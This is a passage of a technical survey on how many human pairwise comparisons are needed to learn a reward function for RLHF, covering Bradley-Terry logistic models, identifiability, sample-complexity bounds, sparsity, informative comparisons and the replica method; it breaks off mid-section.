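# Statistical and computational limits on learning reward functions from human comparisons

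## What does it mean to recover a reward function from comparisons?

A reward function gives each answer or behaviour of an AI system a score, with higher scores meaning better. Nobody can write down such a function for most of what people want from a language model, such as helpfulness and tact, so developers estimate one from human judgements. A labeller reads two answers to the same prompt (the user's question or instruction) and picks the better one. Developers fit a second program, the reward model, to many thousands of these picks, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers use comparisons largely for convenience. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers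 than to write an ideal one. Comparing answers is also often easier than giving them calibrated scores.

One comparison yields at most one bit of information, and only about the difference between two scores. This raises the questions of how many comparisons determine the hidden reward function, whether knowledge of it grows gradually or suddenly, and whether an algorithm that finishes in reasonable time can extract all the information in the data. Answering them precisely requires a definition of "determine", which in turn requires a model of how labellers choose and of what the reward function looks like.

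### A comparison is a logistic-regression example

The usual model of the labeller comes from Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952 for ranking problems. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(labeller picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

When the two scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. These figures come from the logistic curve, which is largely a convention. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) treats it as one member of a family of random-utility models, where using a Gaussian curve instead gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model.

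Now suppose the reward is linear. Each answer A, together with its prompt, has a list of d known numbers φ(A), called its features, and its score is the weighted sum r(A) = ⟨w, φ(A)⟩, where the weight vector w is unknown. In a language model, the features can be the network's final hidden state, a list of numbers computed from the prompt and answer. According to Liu and colleagues, the length of this list is 768 for the small GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, also assume a linear reward. They note in a footnote that this is a simplification, because OpenAI's InstructGPT could keep training the features while learning the reward.

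With a linear reward, the difference of two scores is the score of a difference:

r(A) − r(B) = ⟨w, φ(A)⟩ − ⟨w, φ(B)⟩ = ⟨w, x⟩, where x = φ(A) − φ(B).

The label y is +1 if the labeller picks A and −1 if the labeller picks B. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes P(y | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)). This is logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with the difference vector x as its input. In a toy example, each answer has two features, correct facts and politeness. Answer A has features (3, 1), answer B has (1, 2), and the labeller's weights are w = (1, 0.5). Then x = (2, −1), the score difference ⟨w, x⟩ is 1.5, and the labeller picks A with probability 82%.

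This regression differs from the textbook version in two small ways. It has no intercept, because two identical answers must be equally likely to be chosen. Also, swapping A and B flips the signs of both x and y, so the product yx and the likelihood don't change. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes the model as logistic regression with an antisymmetric structure. The standard way to train a reward model is by maximum likelihood, which finds the w that makes the observed choices most probable.

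### What no amount of data reveals

Adding seven points to the score of every answer to one prompt, and three points to every answer to another, doesn't change the differences within each prompt. The choice probabilities therefore stay the same, and no dataset of within-prompt comparisons can distinguish the new reward function from the original. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) accordingly treats the score as fixed only up to a shift. The shift doesn't affect the ranking of answers to a single prompt, but it means that a score of 7 on one prompt and 4 on another doesn't show which answer is better unless labellers also compare answers across prompts. With enough of those comparisons, the only remaining freedom is to add the same constant to every score.

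In the linear model, the same ambiguity appears as a direction in which w can change without affecting the probability of any comparison in the data. A feature that depends only on the prompt cancels in φ(A) − φ(B), so its weight can take any value. The same is true of other features that don't differ between the two answers in any pair in the dataset. If the answers in every pair have equal length, for example, the weight on length has no effect on the probabilities. Unlike the constant, a wrong weight on length can do harm, because the language model can later change the length of its answers.

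Pukdee and colleagues measure how well a dataset distinguishes between candidate reward functions. Their measure, "connectivity", compares how much two candidates differ on the pairs in the data with how much they differ on the answers one cares about, and takes the worst case over all candidates. For a linear reward, it reduces to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. For a ranking of items, it equals a standard measure of how well connected the comparison graph is, which is zero if the items fall into two groups with no comparison between them. Their bound on the estimation error scales as the inverse of connectivity.

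Whether the scale of the reward can be recovered depends on noise in the labeller's choices. A perfectly consistent labeller always picks the option with the higher score. Multiplying w by ten changes none of these picks, so they can reveal the direction of w but not its length. A Bradley-Terry labeller picks the higher-scoring option 73% of the time when it leads by one point and 88% of the time when it leads by two, so we can estimate the size of the gap, and therefore the length of w, from how often the labeller makes mistakes over repeated comparisons.

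Another limit applies when rewards are random, as when the same behaviour sometimes turns out well and sometimes badly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that if people compare behaviours by their expected total reward, the comparisons cannot distinguish two reward distributions with the same mean. Most later uses of the reward need only the mean anyway.

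Theorists usually remove these ambiguities by assumption. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, require the entries of w to sum to zero and cap its length. These constraints pick one representative from each family of indistinguishable reward functions, and "recovering the reward" then means recovering that representative.

### Teacher and student

Measuring how close an estimate is to the true reward function requires knowing that function, and with real labellers nobody does. The teacher-student model avoids this problem by generating the labels from a known function. A teacher has a randomly drawn weight vector w and uses it to label random difference vectors x, with or without noise. A student produces an estimate ŵ from the vectors and labels, and the theorist compares ŵ with w.

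Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, trace the setting to Gardner and Derrida's work on the perceptron, an artificial neuron that outputs the sign of a weighted sum. Their theorems cover the broader class of generalized linear models, in which a label depends only on ⟨w, x⟩ and some noise. They list applications in signal processing, statistical learning, neural networks and communications, but not human preferences. The theorems are relevant to preferences because a Bradley-Terry comparison with known features is a generalized linear model, by the substitution above.

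They assume that the entries of the difference vectors are independent, with mean zero and equal variance. The zero-mean assumption is mostly harmless for comparisons, because if both answers come from the same source, their average features cancel in the difference. Independence is less realistic, since the features of a real network are correlated. Barbier and colleagues also assume that the student knows the noise model and the distribution of the teacher's weights. Not knowing either can only make the task harder, so the Bayes-optimal error is a lower bound on the error of every real method.

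The yardstick is the overlap ρ, the cosine of the angle between ŵ and w. It is 0 when the student has learned nothing and 1 when the student knows the direction exactly. For Gaussian difference vectors and a teacher without noise, the overlap translates directly into mistakes. The teacher's weights split the space of difference vectors in two along a plane at right angles to w, and the student's do the same along a plane at right angles to ŵ. Teacher and student disagree only about vectors that fall in the two wedges between the planes. If the angle between w and ŵ is θ, the wedges fill a fraction θ/π of all directions, so the student gets a new comparison wrong with probability

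error = arccos(ρ) / π.

An overlap of 0 means 50% errors, as bad as guessing.

### A worked example: adding up the labelled vectors

One of the simplest students adds up the difference vectors, each multiplied by its label: ŵ = y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ. This sums the winner's features minus the loser's over all comparisons. Physicists call it the Hebb rule, after a hypothesis about how connections between neurons strengthen. Horner and Kühn (1996) work out its accuracy in *Neural Networks* with an argument short enough to give in full.

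Take noiseless labels, Gaussian difference vectors with unit variance in each of d directions, and a w of length one. Split each labelled vector yx into a part along w and a part at right angles to it. Along w the label always makes the contribution positive, with an average size of √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so after n comparisons the parts have added up to about 0.80·n. At right angles to w the label carries no information. There the sum is a random walk of n steps through d − 1 dimensions, each step about √d long, and it ends up at a distance of about √(nd) from its start. The tangent of the angle between ŵ and w is the sideways distance over the forward distance:

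tan θ = √(nd) / (n√(2/π)) = √(π / 2α), with α = n/d.

Equivalently ρ = √(2α / (2α + π)). The numbers of comparisons and of features have dropped out, and only their ratio is left.

| Comparisons per feature, α | Overlap ρ | Error on new comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 42% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 4% |

The forward movement grows in proportion to n, the number of comparisons, while the sideways drift grows in proportion to √(nd), where d is the number of features, because each extra feature adds a direction in which to drift. With 10,000 comparisons, the error is therefore 4% for 100 features, 29% for 10,000 and 47% for a million. *Theory of Interacting Neural Networks* states the limiting case, in which any finite number of examples leaves the error at 50% once the dimension is large enough, and an overlap appears only when there are about as many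 examples as dimensions. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, contrasts this with the classical regime, in which the number of unknowns stays fixed as the amount of data grows, so inference eventually becomes nearly perfect.

Real reward models do not obviously live in the classical regime. In one experiment Pukdee and colleagues fitted a linear reward to the frozen features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 4,096 of them, using 10,000 comparisons. That is an α of about 2.4. (The count n presumes independent comparisons. A labeller who ranks K answers at once produces K(K−1)/2 pairs, but they are not worth that many separate judgements.)

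Noisy labels increase the number of comparisons needed by a constant factor, but the argument still holds. If the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model and the score differences have a standard deviation of one, the labeller picks the higher-scoring answer only about 67% of the time. The average forward step then shrinks from 0.80 to 0.41 while the sideways steps stay the same, so the adding-up rule needs about 3.7 times as many comparisons to reach the same angle.

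Adding up is also far from the best a student can do. Without noise, its error falls as 1/√(2πα) for large α, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Horner and Kühn quote an error of about 0.62/α for a student chosen at random from all those that agree with every training example, and about 0.44/α for the Bayes-optimal student. At α = 100, the Bayes-optimal error is below 0.5%, compared with 4% for adding up.

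### Four goals under one name

Papers can mean quite different things by "recovering" a reward. The least demanding goal is weak recovery, an overlap that stays above zero as the dimension grows. The adding-up rule achieves this at any fixed α, however small, but the result may be of little use. In the table, the overlap at α = 0.1 is positive, yet the student still gets 42% of new comparisons wrong. Weak recovery is not always possible at small α. When the label does not depend on the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, Barbier and colleagues find cases in which the student learns nothing until α passes a critical value.

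A small error also requires an estimate close to w, and whether an estimate is close depends on how distance is measured. Zhu and colleagues show that the error of the maximum-likelihood fit shrinks as √(d/n), using a distance that weights each direction by how much the difference vectors in the data vary along it. This distance gives little weight to mistakes in directions the data rarely cover and none to mistakes in directions they never cover.

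Exact recovery means finding w itself, with a probability that tends to one as the problem grows. This is impossible when the weights can take any real value, because a finite list of picks is always consistent with more than one w. The goal makes sense when w comes from a discrete set, for instance when every weight is +1 or −1. Barbier and colleagues use a slightly weaker goal, "almost exact" recovery, in which the average error per weight goes to zero.

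Recovering a reward function can also mean predicting new comparisons correctly, which is what most people test in practice. Pukdee and colleagues define this as the chance that the learned reward puts a new pair of answers in the same order as the true one. An error in the estimated gap between two answers doesn't change their order if it is smaller than the gap itself, so a crude estimate can predict well when most gaps are wide, while even a good one will make mistakes on near-ties. Accuracy also depends heavily on which new pairs are used for testing. They trained the same kind of linear reward on four public preference datasets and tested each resulting reward on one set of general instruction-following comparisons, labelled by a stronger reward model. Agreement was 82% when the training data came from the same source as the test data, but 74% and 75% for the two datasets about safety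 and harmlessness. Noise in human labels also limits how often any reward function can agree with them. For the noisy labeller in the example above, even the true reward function would match only 67% of new picks.

With Gaussian difference vectors, the overlap ρ and the prediction error are both functions of the same angle, so much of the theory uses only ρ. Outside that setting the two measures diverge, and they diverge further when the reward is put to use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers use a learned reward to train an agent rather than to make comparisons, and that this mismatch can lead to worse behaviour than the fit would suggest. In an extreme case, Zhu and colleagues construct problems in which a system that always picks the answer with the highest estimated score provably loses at least 0.1 in expected reward at every sample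 size above one, although the maximum-likelihood fit converges in their weighted distance. This happens because an answer that rarely appears in the data can have a score so inflated that the system picks it. Their remedy is to lower the scores of answers that the data cover thinly.

### Thresholds and the hard phase

Once a goal is fixed, two values of α matter. The statistical threshold is the number of comparisons per feature above which some method reaches the goal, even if it would run for longer than the age of the universe. The algorithmic threshold is the number above which a known polynomial-time method reaches it, that is, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The two may coincide. If they do not, the stretch between them is the hard phase. Along the α axis it looks like this:

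> few comparisons → **impossible** for any method → *statistical threshold* → **hard**: possible, but no known fast method → *algorithmic threshold* → **easy**: a fast method succeeds → many comparisons

Wein uses the labels "easy", "hard" and "impossible", and warns that "easy" means only that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, however ingenious. Theorists can often prove where the impossible region ends, but the line between hard and easy is more difficult to prove. *Notes on Computational-to-Statistical Gaps* (Bandeira, Perry and Wein, 2018) defines this upper threshold as the point below which no efficient algorithm could ever work. Researchers can usually establish only where known algorithms stop working, and a better algorithm could lower that point.

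The best-known example has noiseless labels, random difference vectors and weights that are all +1 or −1. Barbier and colleagues put the statistical threshold for almost exact recovery at α ≈ 1.249, which physicists first obtained with the non-rigorous replica method. Their fast algorithm, a form of approximate message passing, succeeds only above α ≈ 1.493. With 4,096 features, these thresholds are roughly 5,100 and 6,100 comparisons. Between them, an exhaustive search through all 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ candidates would in principle recover the weights almost exactly. Barbier and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that does better than theirs in this range, and they lean towards thinking none exists.

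The jump depends on how the weights are distributed as much as on the comparisons. When the same authors let some weights be zero and drew the others from a Gaussian distribution, the best possible error fell smoothly as α grew, and the fast algorithm achieved that error at every α.

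## How many comparisons does any method need?

### Counting bits

Some limits on learning a reward apply to every algorithm because each comparison conveys at most one bit. Suppose the reward has d weights and each is either +1 or −1, which gives 2^d candidate reward functions. After n comparisons the student has a list of n picks, and only 2^n such lists are possible. If n is smaller than d, some candidates must produce the same list, and no method can tell them apart. The student needs at least d comparisons, or α ≥ 1.

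For random difference vectors and an error-free labeller, the threshold is α ≈ 1.249, about a quarter above this count. The count assumes that every pick provides a full bit of information, which is true only if both outcomes are equally likely given what the student has already seen. Once the student can predict a pick with 90% confidence, the outcome adds only 0.47 bits on average.

A labeller who makes mistakes conveys less. If each pick is right with probability p, independently of the others, it carries at most 1 − H(p) bits, where

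H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a coin that lands heads with probability p. For p = 0.75 the entropy is 0.81 bits, so a pick carries at most 0.19 bits. The d unknown signs contain d bits, so the student needs at least about 5.3d comparisons. With 4,096 weights, that is about 21,700.

A Bradley-Terry labeller errs mostly on near-ties, so each pick conveys more information on average than a pick from an equally accurate labeller who errs equally often on every pair. The noisy labeller in the earlier example was right about 67% of the time, which would convey about 0.09 bits per pick if the errors were spread evenly. Averaging 1 − H(p) over the Bradley-Terry probabilities gives about 0.135 bits per pick, so any method needs at least 7.4 comparisons per unknown sign.

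### From bits to estimation error

Fano's inequality turns this kind of counting into a lower bound on the chance of error. Suppose one of M equally likely candidates is true, and let I be the mutual information, the number of bits that the data reveal about which one it is. In the form given by Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, but measured in bits, the inequality is

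P(wrong candidate) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M.

To pick the right one of M candidates most of the time, a method needs data that carry nearly log₂ M bits, and n comparisons carry at most n bits. By this argument, a student with 2,048 comparisons and 4,096 unknown signs will name the wrong candidate at least half the time. This bound is loose, since the student would have to guess the other 2,048 bits and is almost certain to be wrong. Scarlett and Cevher list this looseness among the method's limitations, but it often doesn't affect how the required number of comparisons grows with d.

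Real-valued weights have infinitely many possible values, so the usual proof chooses a finite set of M candidate weight vectors, each at least 2ε from all the others, and assumes that one of them is the truth. An estimate within ε of the truth is closer to the true candidate than to any other, so an accurate estimator would also identify the candidate. If the data contain too little information to identify it reliably, every estimator must sometimes be off by at least ε. Spreading the candidates out raises the bound on the error but also makes them easier to distinguish, and Scarlett and Cevher describe choosing them as "somewhat of an art".

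Identifying a candidate exactly is more than an estimator needs to do. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) extends the inequality to estimates that only have to land within some distance of the truth. The same idea gives a short derivation of the basic rate for comparisons:

1. Let every weight be +s or −s with unknown signs, and let the difference vectors have unit variance in each of the d directions.
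2. A Bradley-Terry comparison with score difference u carries at most u²/(8 ln 2) ≈ 0.18u² bits. The average of u² is s²d, so n comparisons carry at most 0.18·n·s²·d bits.
3. Choose s² = 2/n. The data then reveal at most 0.36 bits per sign, and with so little information any student gets at least 16% of the signs wrong on average.
4. An estimate with the wrong sign is off by at least s, which adds at least s² = 2/n to the squared error. Over 16% of d weights, this comes to about 0.3·d/n.

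With n comparisons and d features, no method can therefore guarantee a squared error much below d/n. Halving the error requires twice as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features doubles the comparisons needed for the same total error.

### Does the standard fit reach this rate?

Zhu and colleagues show that the maximum-likelihood fit does, up to a constant. In their linear model, the feature vectors have length at most L and the weight vector has length at most B. The comparisons come from a dataset fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, and if the data cover every relevant direction, the squared error is at most

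C · (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n), where γ = 1 / (2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)).

They do not give the value of the constant C, and they measure the error in their weighted distance. For a matching lower bound on estimation error, they cite an argument by Shah and colleagues (2015), who studied items that each have a separate score. The lower bound they prove themselves concerns the quality of the answers a system picks after learning the reward. Even when the data cover the best answers well, every method loses an expected reward of order √(d/n) on some problem.

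Their results also cover labellers who rank K answers at once. Such a ranking carries at most log₂(K!) bits. A ranking of four answers therefore carries at most 4.6 bits, although it implies six pairwise results, and a ranking of nine carries at most 18.5 bits, although it implies 36. A model can be fitted by maximising the probability of each whole ranking, or by splitting each ranking into pairs and treating them as separate comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge at the d/n rate for fixed K, where n is the number of rankings. Their bound for the whole-ranking fit has an extra factor of K⁴, but they think this comes from a loose proof, because that fit has the smaller variance when n is large. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, the whole-ranking fit had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for nine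 answers than for four.

An answer that appears in few comparisons can end up with an inflated score. Suppose answers A, B and C have true scores of 1, 0 and −1, and the dataset has thousands of comparisons between A and B but only one between B and C. With probability 27%, C wins that one comparison. The likelihood then keeps rising with C's estimated score, so the fit raises that score until it reaches the limit set by the cap on the weights. Unless the cap is tight, C ends up with the highest score, and a system that picks the top-scoring answer chooses C, which is two points worse than A. The expected loss is 0.54 points, and more comparisons between A and B don't reduce it.

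A pessimistic fit avoids this mistake. It considers every reward function that is consistent with the data within a margin of error, and rates each option by its lowest score among them, relative to a reference such as a commonly seen answer. One comparison barely constrains C, so C's lowest plausible score is far below its estimate, while A's is close to its estimate. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic fit's loss shrinks as 1/√n on a four-answer problem where the plain fit fails at every sample size. In their simulations of this problem, run 100 times at each of several sample sizes from 10 to 500, the plain fit converged in the weighted distance but still chose badly, while the pessimistic fit's loss went towards zero. The guarantee requires data that cover the best answer, because pessimism also lowers the score of a good answer that labellers rarely saw. Zhu and colleagues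 regard the penalty that keeps InstructGPT close to its original model during training as a practical counterpart to pessimism.

### When only a few features matter

The d/n rate assumes that any of the d weights might matter. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar ask how much easier the problem becomes if only k of them are non-zero. They prove that the best squared error any method can guarantee is then of order

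k log(d/k) / n,

provided that k is small relative to d and the data vary in all directions. Most of this cost comes from finding the relevant features. If 50 out of 4,096 features matter, there are about 10¹¹⁶ possible sets, and it takes 385 bits to say which set is the right one. The proof of the lower bound uses Fano's inequality, with a list of candidates that differ in which weights are non-zero.

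For d = 4,096 and k = 50, k log(d/k) is about 220, so sparsity would reduce the required number of comparisons roughly 19-fold if the constants in front of the two rates were equal, which they need not be.

The estimator that attains the optimal rate fits every possible set of k features separately, which is impossible for 10¹¹⁶ sets. A practical alternative is the ℓ1 estimator, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights to the usual likelihood objective. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, the optimisation is fast, and the user doesn't need to know k. Yao and colleagues prove two guarantees for it:

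- With no condition on how the features are correlated, its squared error is at most of order √(k log d / n). To halve this bound, one needs four times as many comparisons.
- The error falls to order k log d / n if the data satisfy a restricted eigenvalue condition. This requires that changing the weights mainly along a few features always produces a noticeable change in the score differences. Features that nearly duplicate each other violate it, because raising one weight and lowering the other leaves the scores almost unchanged.

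In the example, k log d is about 416, so the faster of these rates would still give a roughly tenfold saving.

On synthetic data with 100 features, the ℓ1 estimator had a smaller error than plain maximum likelihood, especially when few weights were non-zero and comparisons were scarce. Yao and colleagues also trained a linear reward on the 2,048 frozen features of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. The ℓ1 penalty raised test accuracy by at least 3% on a dataset of human preferences between AI-written answers. With 800 comparisons, 4.5% of the learned weights were non-zero, and with 3,200 comparisons 7.5% were. These percentages don't determine a true k, because the penalty weakens as n grows, so the fit keeps more features, and the share had not levelled off.

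They also trained whole networks, applying the penalty only to the last layer. Across three models and two datasets, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points, for example from 66.8% to 67.7% for Llama-3.2-1B. This is weaker evidence because they report the best of 13 penalty strengths and the theorems assume that features stay fixed during training.

### Lopsided comparisons teach little

If one answer is far better than the other, the labeller's pick is nearly certain in advance and reveals little about the size of the gap. Fisher information measures how much the pick reveals, and for large samples its inverse is the smallest variance that an estimate of the gap can have. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability p of picking the better answer rises with the score gap at a rate of p(1 − p), and the variance of the pick is also p(1 − p). The Fisher information is the squared rate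 divided by the variance, so it equals p(1 − p) too. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, about 25 times smaller.

The table gives the number of repeated comparisons needed to estimate a gap with a standard error of half a point.

| Score gap | Better answer wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 38 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.0099 | 404 |
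| 7 | 99.9% | 0.00091 | 4,400 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

For large gaps, the information shrinks roughly as e^(−gap), so the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the gap. The bound of Zhu and colleagues contains a factor of 1/γ², where γ is exactly p(1 − p) at a gap of LB. At LB = 5, this factor is about 22,600. When n is large, Fisher information suggests a factor of only 1/γ, about 150, so part of the exponential growth in the bound comes from the proof.

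*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) gives a sharper analysis for items with separate scores by accounting for how informative each comparison is, instead of treating them all as the worst case. If the scores come from a Gaussian distribution, the earlier bound by Shah and colleagues requires the number of comparisons per pair to grow faster than e^(8√(log d)) log d, where d is the number of items. The new analysis reduces this to (log d)^(5/2), under a condition on which pairs are compared. For 1,000 items, the two expressions are about nine billion and 125.

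Ranking every option can require many comparisons, whatever method is used. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) considers labellers who see several options and name only the winner. It proves that the required number of comparisons can grow as 1/P_min, where P_min is the smallest probability with which any option wins. Two very poor options almost never win, so the data contain little information about which is worse. This lower bound assumes that every pair of options matters equally, but a developer may care only about finding good answers.

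In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) exploit that difference. They study training in which the language model keeps generating new answers for labelling. Some earlier methods compare each new answer with one from the original model. As training progresses, the new answer wins almost every time, even if it is far from the best possible, so the comparisons stop being informative. The paper's algorithm, SE-POPO, instead uses the model from the previous round of training as the opponent. Comparisons with even a weak opponent provide enough information to improve the model's score by a roughly constant number of points. After about R rounds, where R is the largest possible score gap, the opponent is therefore good enough for close comparisons.

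Chen and colleagues prove that a number of comparisons proportional to d·R⁷/ε², up to logarithmic factors, is enough to come within ε of the best expected reward. This bound is polynomial in R rather than exponential, but R⁷ is larger than e^R until R reaches about 21. At that value, the better answer would lose about once in a billion comparisons. The proof also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, though the paper gives an extension to more general models.

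The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a trained reward model in place of human labellers. After three rounds, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, against 73.0% and 72.4% for two earlier methods. The differences are small, and the experiments did not vary R, so they don't test the predicted scaling. A separate comparison tests the explanation more directly. When one of the two answers always came from the original model, the win rate after the third round was 89%, compared with 91% when both came from the current model, and the distribution of rewards hardly changed between the second and third rounds.

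### What a rate leaves out

An error "of order d/n" lies between two constant multiples of d/n. By convention, the constants must not depend on the size of the problem (Chen, Chi and colleagues, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), but they can be far apart. The derivation above gave a lower bound of about 0.3·d/n. If the picks are close to 50-50 and n is much larger than d, the maximum-likelihood fit has a squared error of about 4d/n, over ten times as much.

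Upper bounds can be looser still. For score gaps of at most one point, Yao and colleagues give an upper bound of about 1,280 k log(d/k)/n on the squared error of the exhaustive search. The squared error in this setting cannot exceed 4, so with d = 4,096 and k = 50 the bound is uninformative below about 70,000 comparisons, although the estimator may work well with far fewer.

Rates also don't show sudden changes in the error. As a function of α, d/n is 1/α, which falls smoothly, so a constant multiple of it cannot show a jump like the one at α ≈ 1.249 for weights of +1 or −1. The lower bound for this rate applies when the weights can take any value within some range. Worst-case bounds must also hold for the least favourable weights, and sometimes for the least favourable comparisons. Locating a jump requires the exact error at each α for a stated distribution of weights and difference vectors.

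## How does the replica method predict learning from comparisons?

The replica method predicts the average error at each α, including any jumps, whereas a rate gives only an order of magnitude. The method comes from the physics of spin glasses, magnetic materials in which the force between each pair of atoms is random. Learning a reward from random comparisons has the same structure, in that a very large number of unknowns must fit random data. Gardner and Derrida applied the method to the perceptron in the 1980s, and later authors extended it to generalized linear models, which include comparisons with known features.

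The replica method requires a specified distribution for the weights w and the difference vectors x, and its predictions are exact only as the number of features d goes to infinity. In this section, each weight has a mean square of one, and the score difference is ⟨w, x⟩/√d, so its standard deviation is one for every d.

### From the posterior to a partition function

Before seeing any data, the student assigns each candidate weight vector v a prior probability P₀(v). After n comparisons, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

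P(v | data) = (1/Z) · P₀(v) · P(y₁ | v, x₁) · … · P(yₙ | v, xₙ).

The normalising constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. It equals the probability that a labeller with a candidate's weights would have made exactly the observed picks, averaged over candidates drawn from the prior.

With two features, weights of +1 or −1, and an error-free labeller, there are four candidates. The labeller prefers A in a pair with difference vector (2, −1), which rules out both candidates whose first weight is −1, so Z = 1/2. If the labeller also prefers A in a pair with difference vector (1, 3), only (1, 1) remains and Z = 1/4. When the labeller is error-free, −log₂ Z is the number of bits learned so far.

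Physicists call Z the partition function. If the energy of a candidate is minus the log-probability it gives to the observed picks, the posterior is a Gibbs distribution, the standard description of a physical system at a fixed temperature. Bandeira and colleagues use this correspondence to contrast maximum likelihood, which looks for the single candidate of lowest energy, with the Bayes-optimal estimate of the weights, which averages over the whole posterior. In that average, a large cluster of fairly good candidates can outweigh one excellent candidate.

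The replica method computes the free entropy, (1/d) ln Z, averaged over random datasets. Averaging Z itself would be easier but misleading, because a few unusual datasets dominate the average. Suppose each comparison multiplied Z by either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. After 100 comparisons, the mean of Z would be 0.5¹⁰⁰, about 8 × 10⁻³¹, while a typical value would be 0.3¹⁰⁰, about 5 × 10⁻⁵³. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, whose average describes the typical dataset.

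### Replacing the logarithm with copies

The average of a logarithm is hard to compute directly. The replica method replaces it with averages of powers:

E[ln Z] = limit, as m → 0, of (1/m) · ln E[Zᵐ].

For a single factor of 0.9 or 0.1, the average logarithm is −1.204. The right-hand side is −0.446 at m = 2, −0.693 at m = 1 and −1.198 at m = 0.01, so it approaches the correct value as m shrinks. Powers help because, when m is a whole number, Zᵐ is the partition function of m copies of the student, called replicas, that all see the same data. The teacher's weights come from the same prior and its picks follow the same noise model, so the teacher counts as one more copy, giving m + 1 in total.

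The next step is to average over the difference vectors while holding the copies' weights fixed. Each copy a assigns a random pair of answers a score difference z_a = ⟨w_a, x⟩/√d. With Gaussian difference vectors, the m + 1 score differences are jointly Gaussian, and a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero depends only on its covariances. These are the overlaps between copies,

Q_ab = ⟨w_a, w_b⟩ / d.

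Two sets of copies with the same overlaps therefore contribute equally, whatever their individual weights. The average becomes an integral over a small table of overlaps:

E[Zᵐ] = ∫ exp( d · [ s(Q) + α · e(Q) ] ) dQ.

The entropy s(Q) measures how many sets of weight vectors have the overlaps Q. e(Q) is the logarithm of the probability that m + 1 labellers, each using one copy's weights, would all pick the same answer from a random pair. When the copies are more alike, the labellers agree more often, which raises e(Q), but fewer sets of weight vectors have those overlaps, which lowers s(Q). The number of comparisons enters only through α.

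Because d multiplies the whole exponent, the overlaps that make the bracket largest dominate the integral. With 4,096 features, overlaps whose bracket is 0.01 below the maximum have a weight about e⁴¹ times smaller. The saddle-point method replaces the integral with its largest contribution.

The table of overlaps still has many entries, so the calculation assumes replica symmetry, which means that every pair of distinct copies has the same overlap q. The remaining variables are q and a companion variable r, which arises from counting the weight vectors with a given overlap. The final formula is then simple enough that we can treat m as a real number and let it go to zero.

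### Where the argument is not rigorous

The calculation finds E[Zᵐ] for whole numbers of copies, m, then uses the resulting formula for m close to zero, a step Bandeira and colleagues call "quite bizarre". A function's values at the whole numbers do not determine its values in between. For example, adding sin(πm) leaves the function unchanged at every whole number but changes its slope at zero, which the method uses.

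The order of the limits is also unjustified. The definition takes m to zero with the number of features d fixed, then takes d to infinity. The saddle-point method takes d to infinity first, and the calculation doesn't show that both orders give the same result.

Replica symmetry is better justified here than in most of physics. If the student knows the correct prior and noise model, the true weights, given the data, have the same distribution as a random draw from the posterior. The overlap between the teacher and a copy must therefore behave like the overlap between two copies. Bandeira and colleagues note that replica symmetry always holds for such a posterior. It can fail if the student uses the wrong noise level, because the candidates may then split into clusters, with one overlap within a cluster and another between clusters.

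### The formula for the free entropy

For a generalized linear model, the calculation gives

free entropy = sup over q, inf over r, of { ψ(r) + α·Ψ(q) − r·q/2 }.

For each q, "inf over r" means taking the lowest value over all r ≥ 0, and "sup over q" means choosing the q between 0 and 1 that makes this lowest value highest. The functions ψ and Ψ each describe a learning problem with a single unknown number.

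**ψ(r)** comes from estimating one weight W from a noisy reading √r·W + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of one. A larger r means a clearer reading. Up to a simple term in r, ψ(r) is the negative of the information the reading gives about W. It depends on the prior for the weights but not on the labeller.

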